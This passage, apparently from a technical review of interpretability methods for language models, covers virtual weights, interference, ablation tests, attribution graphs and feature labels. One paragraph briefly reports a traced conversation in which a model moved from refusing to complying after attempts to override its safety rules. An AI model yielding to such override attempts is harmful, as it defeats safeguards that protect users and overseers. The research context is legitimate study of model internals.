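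Neither definition is practical for a large model. Removing each virtual weight in turn requires a test for every pair of features, and Anthropic's dictionaries have tens of millions of features. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four heuristics for identifying real weights with less computation: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect weighted towards strong downstream activations, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The heuristics looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they kept than by how many real weights they found, because many real weights contribute little.

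### Weighting by co-activation

Two of these heuristics multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. Ameisen and colleagues adopted the first, expected residual attribution (ERA), from Dunefsky and colleagues. With i as the upstream feature, j as the downstream one and E as the average over tokens, it is:

ERA = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] × V_ij

The term 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the downstream feature is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens on which the downstream feature is strongly active:

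TWERA = (E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

On the four tokens used earlier to calculate co-activation, U has activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0, and D has 3, 0, 3 and 0. Suppose V is 0.5. Both features are active only on the first token, so the average in ERA is 4/4 = 1 and ERA is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For TWERA, the average product is 12/4 = 3 and D's average is 6/4 = 1.5. Their ratio is 2, so TWERA is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

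The ratio in TWERA is U's average activation, weighted by D's activation on each token. TWERA therefore estimates how much U typically adds to D's score when D is active. Adding four tokens on which both features are inactive would halve ERA but leave TWERA unchanged.

With some invented upstream features for D, the adjustment works like this:

| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
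|---|---|---|---|
| "court" | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| "recipe" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal prose | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the large but unused weight from "recipe", as intended. It also ranks formal prose above "court", although the virtual weight from formal prose is only a tenth as large. Ameisen and colleagues saw this effect in an 18-layer research model, where many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation and does more than remove interference.

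One drawback is that the ranking depends on the text. Suppose D is equally active on ten tokens of a legal document and U is active on only one of them, with an activation of 4. U's weighted average falls to 0.4 and TWERA to 0.2, a fifth of its previous value, although the model has not changed.

TWERA also misses complete inhibition. The tennis feature has a negative weight that keeps D inactive on sports reports. If it always does so, the two features are never active together and TWERA is zero, as it is for "recipe". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by co-occurrence will miss cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

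The main example is a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept the most interpretable ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence that the remaining links are real. Features that are active on the same text tend to concern the same subject, so any ranking that favors co-activation will produce more thematic links, even if the virtual weights contribute little.

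Weights between features that are never active together are better evidence of interference. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their links on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together on other text. For negative weights, the lack of co-activation is ambiguous, because the weight itself could be preventing the features from being active together.

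*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a related adjustment for two features in the same dictionary. It multiplies the dot product of their decoder directions by the average product of their activations, then separates how much the directions overlap, how often the features are active together and how strongly. This helps distinguish a large overlap between features that are almost never active together from a small overlap between features that constantly are. Unlike TWERA, the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show which feature is upstream.

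Another approach is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining links made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. They could check these interpretations against every possible pair of two-digit numbers, but there is no such complete set of inputs for a theme like lawsuits.

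*Circuit Insights* avoids co-activation statistics because they depend on the dataset. It keeps only virtual weights at least three standard deviations from the average and collects the tokens associated with the upstream features they connect. It then runs the model on each token separately and keeps the tokens that activate the downstream feature. This works for features that respond to particular words. A version of D that needs two legal words together would be inactive on each word alone, so the check would reject every token. The method also assumes that meaningful weights stand out by size, but the base64 feature is a counterexample.

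### A language model rewritten as virtual weights

Toy networks show that interference can occur, but not how much of it a trained language model has. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures it in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues left out normalisation so that the virtual weights would be exact, and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP. They then wrote out every direct connection between the input tokens and positions, the features and the output logits, straight through the residual stream and through each of the four attention heads. They did the same for the pairs of inputs that determine where each head attends. This produced about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original once a correction for the transcoder's error is added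 back.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". Three routes contribute to this prediction, but none gives its largest boost to "E". The direct route from the input most strongly boosts " Mrs", attention boosts "ely", and the MLP boosts "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three routes raise it somewhat. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which would give "INutions".

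To find out whether such a weight matters, Turner and colleagues score it in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. They estimate it as:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's contribution to every logit, and Var_p is the variance of those contributions when each output token counts according to its probability p. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a single logit j, this simplifies to:

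effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

Suppose "IN" has a weight of 1 to "E" and 2 to "utions", and the model gives "E" a probability of 0.5 and "utions" a probability of 0.0001. The effectiveness of the weight to "E" is ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. For "utions" it is ½ × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, about 600 times smaller even though the weight is twice as large, because changing the score of a very unlikely token has little effect on the model's predictions.

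Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight to a single logit, the change at each token is:

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the correct next token

The final term, sw, applies only when j is the correct token. In the invented example, removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by 0.62 when "E" is correct and lowers it by 0.38 when it isn't, so the weight lowers the loss overall if "E" is correct more than 38% of the time. This applies the second of the two definitions above to a trained language model.

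By these measures, the real weight from "IN" to "utions" is interference. The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible upper-case continuations.

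Raw virtual weights are sometimes reliable. For example, one feature is active on Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European". These weights are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But this sorting doesn't remove all the interference, because some of the most harmful weights are also among the more effective.

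A feature for newlines in code shows how a list of weights can mislead even when the weights matter. Position in the text has little net effect on the feature, although its largest positive weights are for positions, because attention brings in almost exactly opposite contributions that nearly cancel them. The newline token has only a small positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have the most negative ones. The feature's main input comes through attention, from earlier tokens typical of code, such as "public". That input reaches newlines and other whitespace alike, and the negative weights keep the feature mostly inactive on the other whitespace. Effectiveness picked out these negative weights because, for links to features, Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's activation without the weight. This includes cases where the weight keeps the feature inactive, which TWERA can't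 detect.

To see how typical these cases are, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The size of a virtual weight distinguished helpful from harmful weights much less reliably than its effectiveness did.

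Turner and colleagues found that many weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, and assigning every token equal probability gives a loss of 8.32. Performance was much worse when they kept only 1% of the weights, which is roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

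Removing interference therefore still leaves a circuit too large for a person to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of these were too close to zero to be sure, but even the clearly helpful ones would amount to tens of millions across the whole model. Far fewer weights are needed if some loss of performance is acceptable. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of weights tested one at a time, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

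Turner and colleagues conclude that a better measure of importance would help little, and that the problem is more likely the units they measured the weights between. If the model works with parts of speech, for example, a single rule about nouns would appear as thousands of separate weights between words. This is the same problem as with the 50 animal attributes, so a helpful link between two word features may be only a fragment of a rule about something more general.

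One alternative is to divide the model's parameters directly into components, without first choosing features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that one such method recovers known mechanisms in toy models, but that nobody has tested whether it separates them from interference of a known size. Olah and colleagues also doubt the method's assumption that mechanisms add up to the model's parameters. In their counterexample, the model has to double two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so dividing it into a part for each feature would make no sense.

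### Learning which weights to keep

Scoring weights one at a time can miss how they work together. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains scores for all the weights together. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and sets a soft switch on each weight, so that the switches add up to k and the highest-scoring weights are most fully on. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k keeps changing, the scores have to rank the weights well whether the network keeps a few of them or nearly all.

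They tried this on the second toy network of Olah and colleagues, but fixed the matrix that compresses the inputs at random values because this reproduced the original behaviour more consistently. Their method identified important weights clearly better than virtual weight size, ERA, TWERA and frequency of co-activation. So did Expected Gradients, an existing method that averages the slope of the loss over partly ablated versions of the network. The best version of the learned scores also ranked the harmful weights last, so removing them lowered the network's loss below that of the complete network.

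The toy network may be an unusually hard test for TWERA. Its inputs are independent of each other, so co-activation carries much less information about subject matter than it does in real text. But the true circuit has no negative weights, so the comparison doesn't test TWERA's main weakness. The network also has only 16,384 virtual weights, about a twenty-thousandth as many as the tiny language model. Drori's learned switches, described earlier, do come from a real language model.

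### Filtering by theme

A much easier filter uses the features' labels, keeping a large virtual weight only if the two features have a plausible connection in meaning. This would have removed the weights from "IN" to "utions" and from French word endings to Arabic script. The experiment with two separate groups also gives some reason to distrust weights between subjects that never occur together. Some links that would pass the filter seem to be real. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm.

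The filter would also discard links that affect the model's behavior. The same researchers found that Haiku has features that produce "can't answer" responses, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. The "Michael Jordan" and "can't answer" features share no theme, but the link between them helps explain why the model answers questions about Jordan and not about an invented name. Filtering by co-activation could also discard this link, because the "can't answer" feature is inactive whenever the suppression succeeds.

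A plausible theme also doesn't rule out interference. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a reason why related features would have overlapping directions even when the ideal circuit would keep them separate. Some interference, under the first definition, should therefore look thematic. A filter based on labels would keep this interference, along with any weight between features whose labels match only because they are vague.

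The most serious objection to filtering weights by theme is that the remaining links can't show that the model tends to connect related features. Suppose a model has 1,000 large weights, of which 400 are real, and that the labels match for 75% of the real weights and 10% of the others. Filtering by theme keeps 300 real weights and 60 false ones, which raises the share of real weights from 40% to 83%. That may be useful to someone looking for candidates to test. But all of the remaining links are thematic because the filter removed the rest, including 100 real ones, so researchers can't tell from them that only 75% of the real links were thematic.

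Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by their effect on the output, without using the tokens' meaning or spelling, and only then saw that the top continuations were all in upper case. Because the sorting did not favour upper case, this pattern is evidence about the model. If they had first selected only upper-case tokens, they would have got a similar list but learned much less from it.

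## Testing dependence by intervention

To test how much the model relies on the route a virtual weight describes, researchers change the upstream feature on real text and measure the effect on the downstream one. This is the most direct test of dependence, but the result also depends on how the rest of the model responds.

### Setting one feature to zero

The basic test of a link from U, the "court" feature, to D, the lawsuits feature, has four steps:

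1. Choose texts on which U is active. Where U is already zero, removing it changes nothing.
2. Run the model on these texts and record D's activation.
3. Run the model again with U set to zero, and let the later layers recompute everything that follows.
4. Take the fall in D's average activation and divide it by D's standard deviation.

The division allows comparisons between features with very different activation scales, and Droste and colleagues used it for the same reason.

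For step 3, researchers subtract what U wrote from the residual stream:

x_new = x − a_U d_U

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this formula to whole sets of features. The formula leaves in place everything the dictionary failed to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gets the same result by zeroing the chosen features, decoding the rest and adding back the original reconstruction error. Without that last step, the test would also remove the reconstruction error, and this second change can have a large effect. When Marks and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's residual stream with its reconstruction, without removing any features, the model's loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer.

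A single ablation can test many links because it affects every later layer. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) does this in models trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It zeroes one feature, runs the model on 200 cells and records the average change in every feature of every later dictionary.

### When one word drives both features

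Suppose the word "court" produces a signal w in the residual stream, which is 10 when the word is present and 0 otherwise. U copies this signal, so U = w. D reads mostly the word itself and only a little of U:

D = 0.7w + 0.1U

| Situation | w | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "court" present | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| "court" absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "court" present, U set to zero | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| "court" absent, U set to 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

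Only the first two rows occur on ordinary text, so U and D are perfectly correlated, and a regression of D on U gives a weight of 0.8, eight times the true value. Adding w to the regression doesn't help, because U and w are always equal, so any two weights that add up to 0.8 fit the data exactly.

The ablation in the third row distinguishes them. Without U, D falls only from 8 to 7, so U supplies an eighth of D's activation and the word supplies the rest by another route. D's dependence on U therefore explains little of why the two features are active together. If D were 0.8w, the correlation would be the same, but the ablation would have no effect.

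A fall of 1 in D's activation is 0.25 standard deviations if half the tokens in the sample are "court", but about 4 standard deviations if only one in a thousand is. Rarity can therefore make a small effect look strong, as it can with Droste and colleagues' threshold. A report of an ablation should also give the share of D's activation that was lost, which is 12.5% in both cases.

The fourth row tests whether U can activate D without the word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a feature's direction can show that the feature is sufficient in that context, but may bypass the computation that normally produces it. Here, U is sufficient to activate D weakly, although in ordinary text U never acts without the word.

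### Direct, mediated and copied effects

Ablating U can lower D's activation because D takes input directly from U, because U affects something between them, or because D is a copy of U. All three count as dependence, but they support different explanations of the model.

Suppose U and D belong to residual-stream dictionaries on either side of one layer, and U has an activation of 10 and D an activation of 8. In the direct case, U adds 3 to D's score and the layer adds 5 using other features. In the mediated case, the layer reads U and writes a new direction for legal disputes, which supplies all 8. In the copying case, U's direction passes through the layer unchanged and D reads it again.

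| Intervention | D if direct | D if mediated | D if copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Set U to zero | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Set U to zero and freeze the layer's output | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Keep U and remove the layer's output | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Freezing a component means holding it at its value from the original run, so it can't respond to the loss of U. In a real model, one link can combine all these effects. If D falls by 5 when everything can respond and by 2 when the layer is frozen, the layer accounts for the other 3.

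Researchers can also freeze only part of the layer. If they freeze the attention weights and the effect becomes smaller, U was acting partly by changing where the heads attend, as the aunt-or-uncle features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Freezing individual features can show which ones the effect passes through.

The last row of the table isolates what the layer adds. Droste and colleagues did this for the MLP by subtracting its output from the residual stream and encoding the result with the same dictionary. If a feature keeps its activation after the subtraction, that activation must have come from somewhere other than the MLP. This alone doesn't establish that D is a copy of U, because D could depend on a mixture of several features that were all present before the layer. If D is a plain copy, it should also fall to zero when U does.

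In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used freezing to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an", and features for "accountant" are already active. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where it was the correct article. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, so the "accountant" features seem to act largely through other features that promote "a" or "an", rather than by promoting "an" directly. The "accountant" features share no theme with these article features, just as "Michael Jordan" shares none with "can't answer".

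### When an ablation misleads

An ablation can miss a real dependence when another feature compensates for the missing one. Suppose feature D reads feature U and a backup feature B, each with weight 0.5, and B's activation is 10 − U. When U is 10, B is zero and D is 5. When U is ablated to zero, B rises to 10 and D is still 5. An ordinary ablation therefore finds no effect, although U supplied all of D's activation in the original run. Freezing B at zero while ablating U reveals the dependence, because D then falls to zero.

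Redundancy has a similar result without any component changing its behaviour. If either "plaintiff" or "sued" is enough to bring D to its maximum, removing one doesn't change D while the other is active, so researchers have to remove both to see an effect.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It identifies layer-9 features that respond when a particular name is the correct answer. Removing 15 of them together reduced the average gap between the right and wrong names' logits only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways in the network, but the features might also have been minor contributors, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. A small effect is therefore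 weaker evidence against dependence than a large effect is for it.

An ablation can also produce an effect that would never occur in normal use. U is almost never zero on a sentence containing "court", even though zero is the most common value for a sparse feature. Setting U to zero on such a sentence gives the later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, and D may change because that combination is unusual. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing many prompts and comparing the results with controls for this reason.

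As another precaution, researchers can take the replacement value from a real text. Marks and colleagues, for example, paired "The teacher" with "The teachers", ran the model on the first and gave one component the value it had on the second. That component's value is then realistic, but its combination with the model's other values may not be. Researchers can also reduce U by a tenth or a half before removing it completely. If D falls steadily as U is reduced, the effect is less likely to be an artefact of complete removal.

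### Estimating many ablations at once

Exact ablation requires a new run of the model for every feature. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this for 4,065 features at one layer, using 20 cells and measuring the effects at three later layers. The runs took 17.7 hours on a single Apple M2 Max chip. That is manageable, but language-model dictionaries can have millions of features, and the effects change from prompt to prompt.

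An attribution graph replaces these runs with estimates based on slopes. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks and colleagues built graphs of this kind from SAE features, starts from the exact effect of a change on some measure m of the model's behaviour:

effect = m(with a set to a_new) − m(original)

It then approximates this with the slope of m at the original activation:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a_new − a)

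For an ablation, a_new is zero, so the estimate is −a × ∂m/∂a. This method, called attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for a pair of texts. The backward pass calculates the slopes for every feature at once. In the common-cause example, with D as the measure, the slope with respect to U is 0.1, so the estimated effect of removing U is −0.1 × 10 = −1, which exactly matches the true effect.

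The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between U's current value and its new one. Suppose U affects D only through an intermediate feature M, where M = ReLU(U − 4) and D = M. With U at 10, D is 6 and the slope is 1. Attribution patching predicts that setting U to zero will lower D by 10, but D can only fall by 6. The method can also underestimate an effect. With U at 3, the slope is zero, so it predicts no change in D from raising U to 10, although D would rise to 6.

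Integrated gradients takes more computation because it averages the slope at several points between the old and new values. Marks and colleagues used ten points. In this example, those would be the whole numbers from 0 to 9. The slope is 1 at five of them, so the estimate is a fall of 5, which is much closer to the true value.

On prompts about subject–verb agreement, they compared both estimates with exact effects in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably. This matters for studying themes because many single-word features are in the early layers. Links from these features to thematic ones are therefore among those that attribution patching estimates least reliably.

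The meaning of a link also differs between graphs. Marks and colleagues measured how much the upstream feature affects the model's output by directly changing the downstream feature, with everything in between frozen. Their weight is approximately a product:

link = (direct change in D from changing U) × (effect of one unit of D on the output measure)

If removing U directly lowers D by 3, and each unit of D adds 0.2 to the measure, the link has a size of 0.6. If D doesn't affect the chosen output, the link is zero however strongly D depends on U. A missing link in such a graph is therefore not evidence that the two features are unrelated. The newer attribution graphs described earlier use U's effect on D's score instead, then keep the features and links that matter most to the output.

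To check whether a circuit as a whole explained the model's behaviour, Marks and colleagues set every feature outside it to its average value. About 100 features in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B were enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the correct verb form. But they left the first third of each circuit out of this check, because early features tend to respond to specific tokens and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The check therefore supports only the later part of the explanation, not the links from individual words.

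*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library for building attribution graphs. According to its project page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library computes the direct effect of every active transcoder feature, reconstruction error and input token on each later feature and output. It also lets users set features to any value and observe how the output changes. The direct effects are computed with attention weights and normalisation held fixed, so the graph's predictions can be wrong when an ablation lets these change.

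A correct link can also be hard to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that a single link between features at different tokens can pass through dozens of attention components. They trained existing models further to use fewer connections between tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with only a small increase in loss. This made it easier to identify the heads responsible for a link. However, the additional training changes the model, so a simple path in the new version may not exist in the original.

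### Training for fewer dependences

Ordinary dictionaries have no incentive to make the connections between them simple. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add one. They train two TopK dictionaries together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and consider the function that turns the first set of feature activations into the second. Its Jacobian J contains the slope of every output feature with respect to every input feature. The loss penalises large slopes:

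loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, the first two terms are average reconstruction errors, and k is the number of features that each dictionary keeps active. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only the slopes between active features can be nonzero, so with k at 32, each token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 nonzero entries. This makes the method practical, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary dictionary.

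In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At a moderate setting, reconstruction was only slightly worse than in ordinary dictionaries, and automatic interpretability scores were about the same. Higher settings made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output dictionary.

A penalty on connections could make any network look orderly, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a model with random weights. The slopes were much sparser in the trained model, where the penalty also made more difference. This suggests that the method finds some structure the language model learned, but it doesn't establish that each remaining link is a meaningful step. Farnik and colleagues found that interpreting the linked pairs properly was "very subtle and complex".

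A slope describes only small changes, so they also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from input features whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature. Most slopes in these dictionaries are close to zero, so the figure may mainly reflect pairs with little or no connection. The method also covers only one MLP at a time. In our example, it could show how "court" and "plaintiff" combine once attention has brought them to the same token, but not how attention brought them there.

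### Links between features for whole turns

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tested link weights on a larger scale in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They averaged a model's activations over each turn in a conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. Averaging removes much of the detail about individual words, so the resulting features tend to describe the topic or style of a turn and are close to themes by design.

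For an upstream feature A and a downstream feature B, the link weight is:

weight = a_A × average over A's turn of (d_A · g_t)

Here a_A is A's activation, d_A is its decoder direction, and g_t is the slope of B's average score with respect to the residual stream at token t. Der and colleagues built three graphs for each of 300 conversations in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, one with turn-averaged features, one with ordinary per-token features and one with a mixture of the two. For each of the 40 largest links between layers in each graph, they added one unit of the upstream feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the downstream feature's score, making 36,000 interventions in total.

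The sign of the link matched the sign of the change in nearly 100% of cases, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Larger weights also tended to go with larger effects. The correlations were weaker for turn-averaged features, and they fell as conversations got longer.

This is good evidence that strong links point in the right direction, at least for small changes. It is weaker evidence about ablation, because adding one unit is usually a much smaller change than removing a feature. The comparison of sizes is also imperfect, because the link weight includes A's activation, but the intervention adds one unit however active A is. Suppose one link has an activation of 10 and an average slope of 0.1, and another has an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.5. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, but the second responds five times as strongly to the intervention. Some of the disagreement would therefore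 occur even if the slopes were perfect.

The study also shows why the coherence of a graph's labels is a poor measure of its accuracy. Der and colleagues traced a conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to complying and finally to repeating itself. With turn-averaged features, the path ran from AI safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons to attempts to override safety rules, and then to repetitive text. With per-token features, it led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which they considered to have no coherent causal relationship with the output. Yet across the 300 conversations, per-token links ranked the effects of interventions more accurately than turn-averaged links did.

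### Features near the cut-off

The estimates have a further problem in TopK dictionaries, because a feature's activation depends on its rank. Suppose a dictionary keeps the two highest scores, and three downstream features score 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9. Removing U lowers the score of the middle one by 0.2, to 3.8:

| Downstream feature | Activation before | Predicted after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
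| Appeals | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Lawsuits (D) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Contracts | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |

The graph correctly predicts the change in D's score, but its prediction is based on the same two features staying active. D instead becomes inactive and the "contracts" feature replaces it, so the prediction misses nearly all of the resulting change.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK dictionaries at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. Reducing an upstream feature by only a tenth changed which downstream features were active in 19% to 25% of cases.

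Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every downstream score and then picks the top k again. Error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. For ablations between layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error in a pair of TopK dictionaries fell from 0.739 with the standard graph to 0.121 with the margin graph. In a pair of ReLU dictionaries, which have no top-k selection, it fell from 0.075 to 0.022. Most of the standard graph's error in the TopK pair therefore came from the selection rule, not from poor estimates of the scores.

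Differences in method help reconcile Li's results with those of Farnik and colleagues, who found that slopes were very accurate. Farnik and colleagues tested pairs in which both features were already active, reduced the upstream feature without necessarily removing it, and looked only at the MLP. Li removed features completely, included attention, and counted downstream features that became active.

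Better predictions of the features did not give better predictions of the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M to predict how the ablation would change its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

The swap between "lawsuits" and "contracts" shows how this can happen. It removes one direction at a strength of 4.0 and adds another at 3.9, which looks like a large change in the model. But the scores barely moved, so the activation may hardly have changed. The dictionary would then be representing almost the same vector with different features, and its reconstruction error would change to make up the difference. Li's patch kept the old reconstruction error, which left the exaggerated change in place. In the public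 TopK pairs, the combined change from features that entered or left was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation.

The problem also affects chains of links. When Li predicted features two layers later by converting the change at the middle layer into features, the median error was 0.884 with the standard graph. Carrying the change through both layers in the residual stream reduced the error to 0.053. A path of several accurate links can therefore poorly predict how its first feature affects its last.

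Therefore, even if D's activation falls to zero, that is not enough to establish that D depends on U. In the table, U changed D's score by only 5%, and a feature with no connection to lawsuits could have produced the same result by raising a competitor's score. Researchers should record D's score before selection as well as its activation. To test a single link, they should also run the ablation rather than rely on a graph. Li found that on a fast graphics processor, recomputing all 48 interventions at one token took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

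### Controls for an ablation

Removing almost any active feature will change something downstream, so the fall in D needs a comparison. The simplest control is a random feature that is active at the same token and writes a vector of the same length:

a_C ‖d_C‖ = a_U ‖d_U‖

Matching only the lengths of the decoder directions, as Liu and Deng did, isn't enough. If no feature matches exactly, the researcher can partially remove a larger one.

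Several of the studies above used controls of this kind. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed random feature sets of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also matched how often and how strongly the features were active, and repeated the control 20 times. In every case, removing the chosen features harmed the model's performance more than the average control did. Hanna and Ameisen compared their "accountant" features with random features active at the same token. Removing the random features occasionally reduced performance too, so a drop alone would have been weak evidence. Strengthening the random features never improved performance, while strengthening the accountant features did.

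The number of controls limits what a researcher can conclude. If U had no special connection to D, it would still have a 1 in 21 chance of producing a larger effect than all 20 random controls. That may be acceptable for one link chosen in advance. But if a researcher tested 1,000 unrelated pairs, about 48 would pass, and keeping only those with matching labels would make the false links look convincing.

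Random features usually concern other subjects, so removing them can't show whether the effect is specific to U or common to legal features in general. Distinguishing these requires a feature with the same theme but no predicted link to D, such as one for "judge". It should be active at the same token and contribute the same amount. Its decoder direction should not be close to U's, or removing it would also remove part of U.

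Suppose removing U lowers D's score by 3, while removing random features lowers it by an average of 0.2. If removing "judge" lowers it by 0.3, the result supports a specific link from U to D. If removing "judge" lowers it by 2.8, D may respond to anything that carries a general legal signal, or the graph may have missed a real link between "judge" and D. Either way, the prediction that U matters and "judge" doesn't has failed, even though removing U had a large effect.

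## What a thematic label says about a feature's causal role

Researchers usually use labels to choose both controls, such as "judge", and the links they want to test. A label normally describes only where a feature is most active, so two features with the same label can have different inputs, different effects or both.

### What made the feature active

Attention moves information between positions, so a feature can be most active at one position because of something at another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found an example in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In one image, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They traced this activation back through the model to the input patches and found that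 it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature was active only when spilled pills appeared with a frowning face. A label based on the most active patch would have been about the floor.

To check the tracing method, the researchers started with a blank image, gradually restored patches of the original, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned much faster when they first restored the patches with the largest traced contributions than when they first restored the most active patches. The comparison is fair because both orders involve mostly blank images, so both are equally affected by how unusual these inputs are for the model. The researchers also inspected the first 100 features at each layer for this kind of mismatch. They found few cases before layer 9 and about 14 at layer 22, though they judged each one by eye.

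Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, traced the activations of individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the words of the text. They could explain a neuron's activation well from the eight preceding tokens only in the first three layers. Dictionary features may behave differently from neurons, but a label written from a highlighted word and its neighbours could easily miss the cause in text too. Missing the cause would also misdirect a search for upstream features. For "Despair", the pills and the face are a better place to start that search than the floor.

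### What the feature changes

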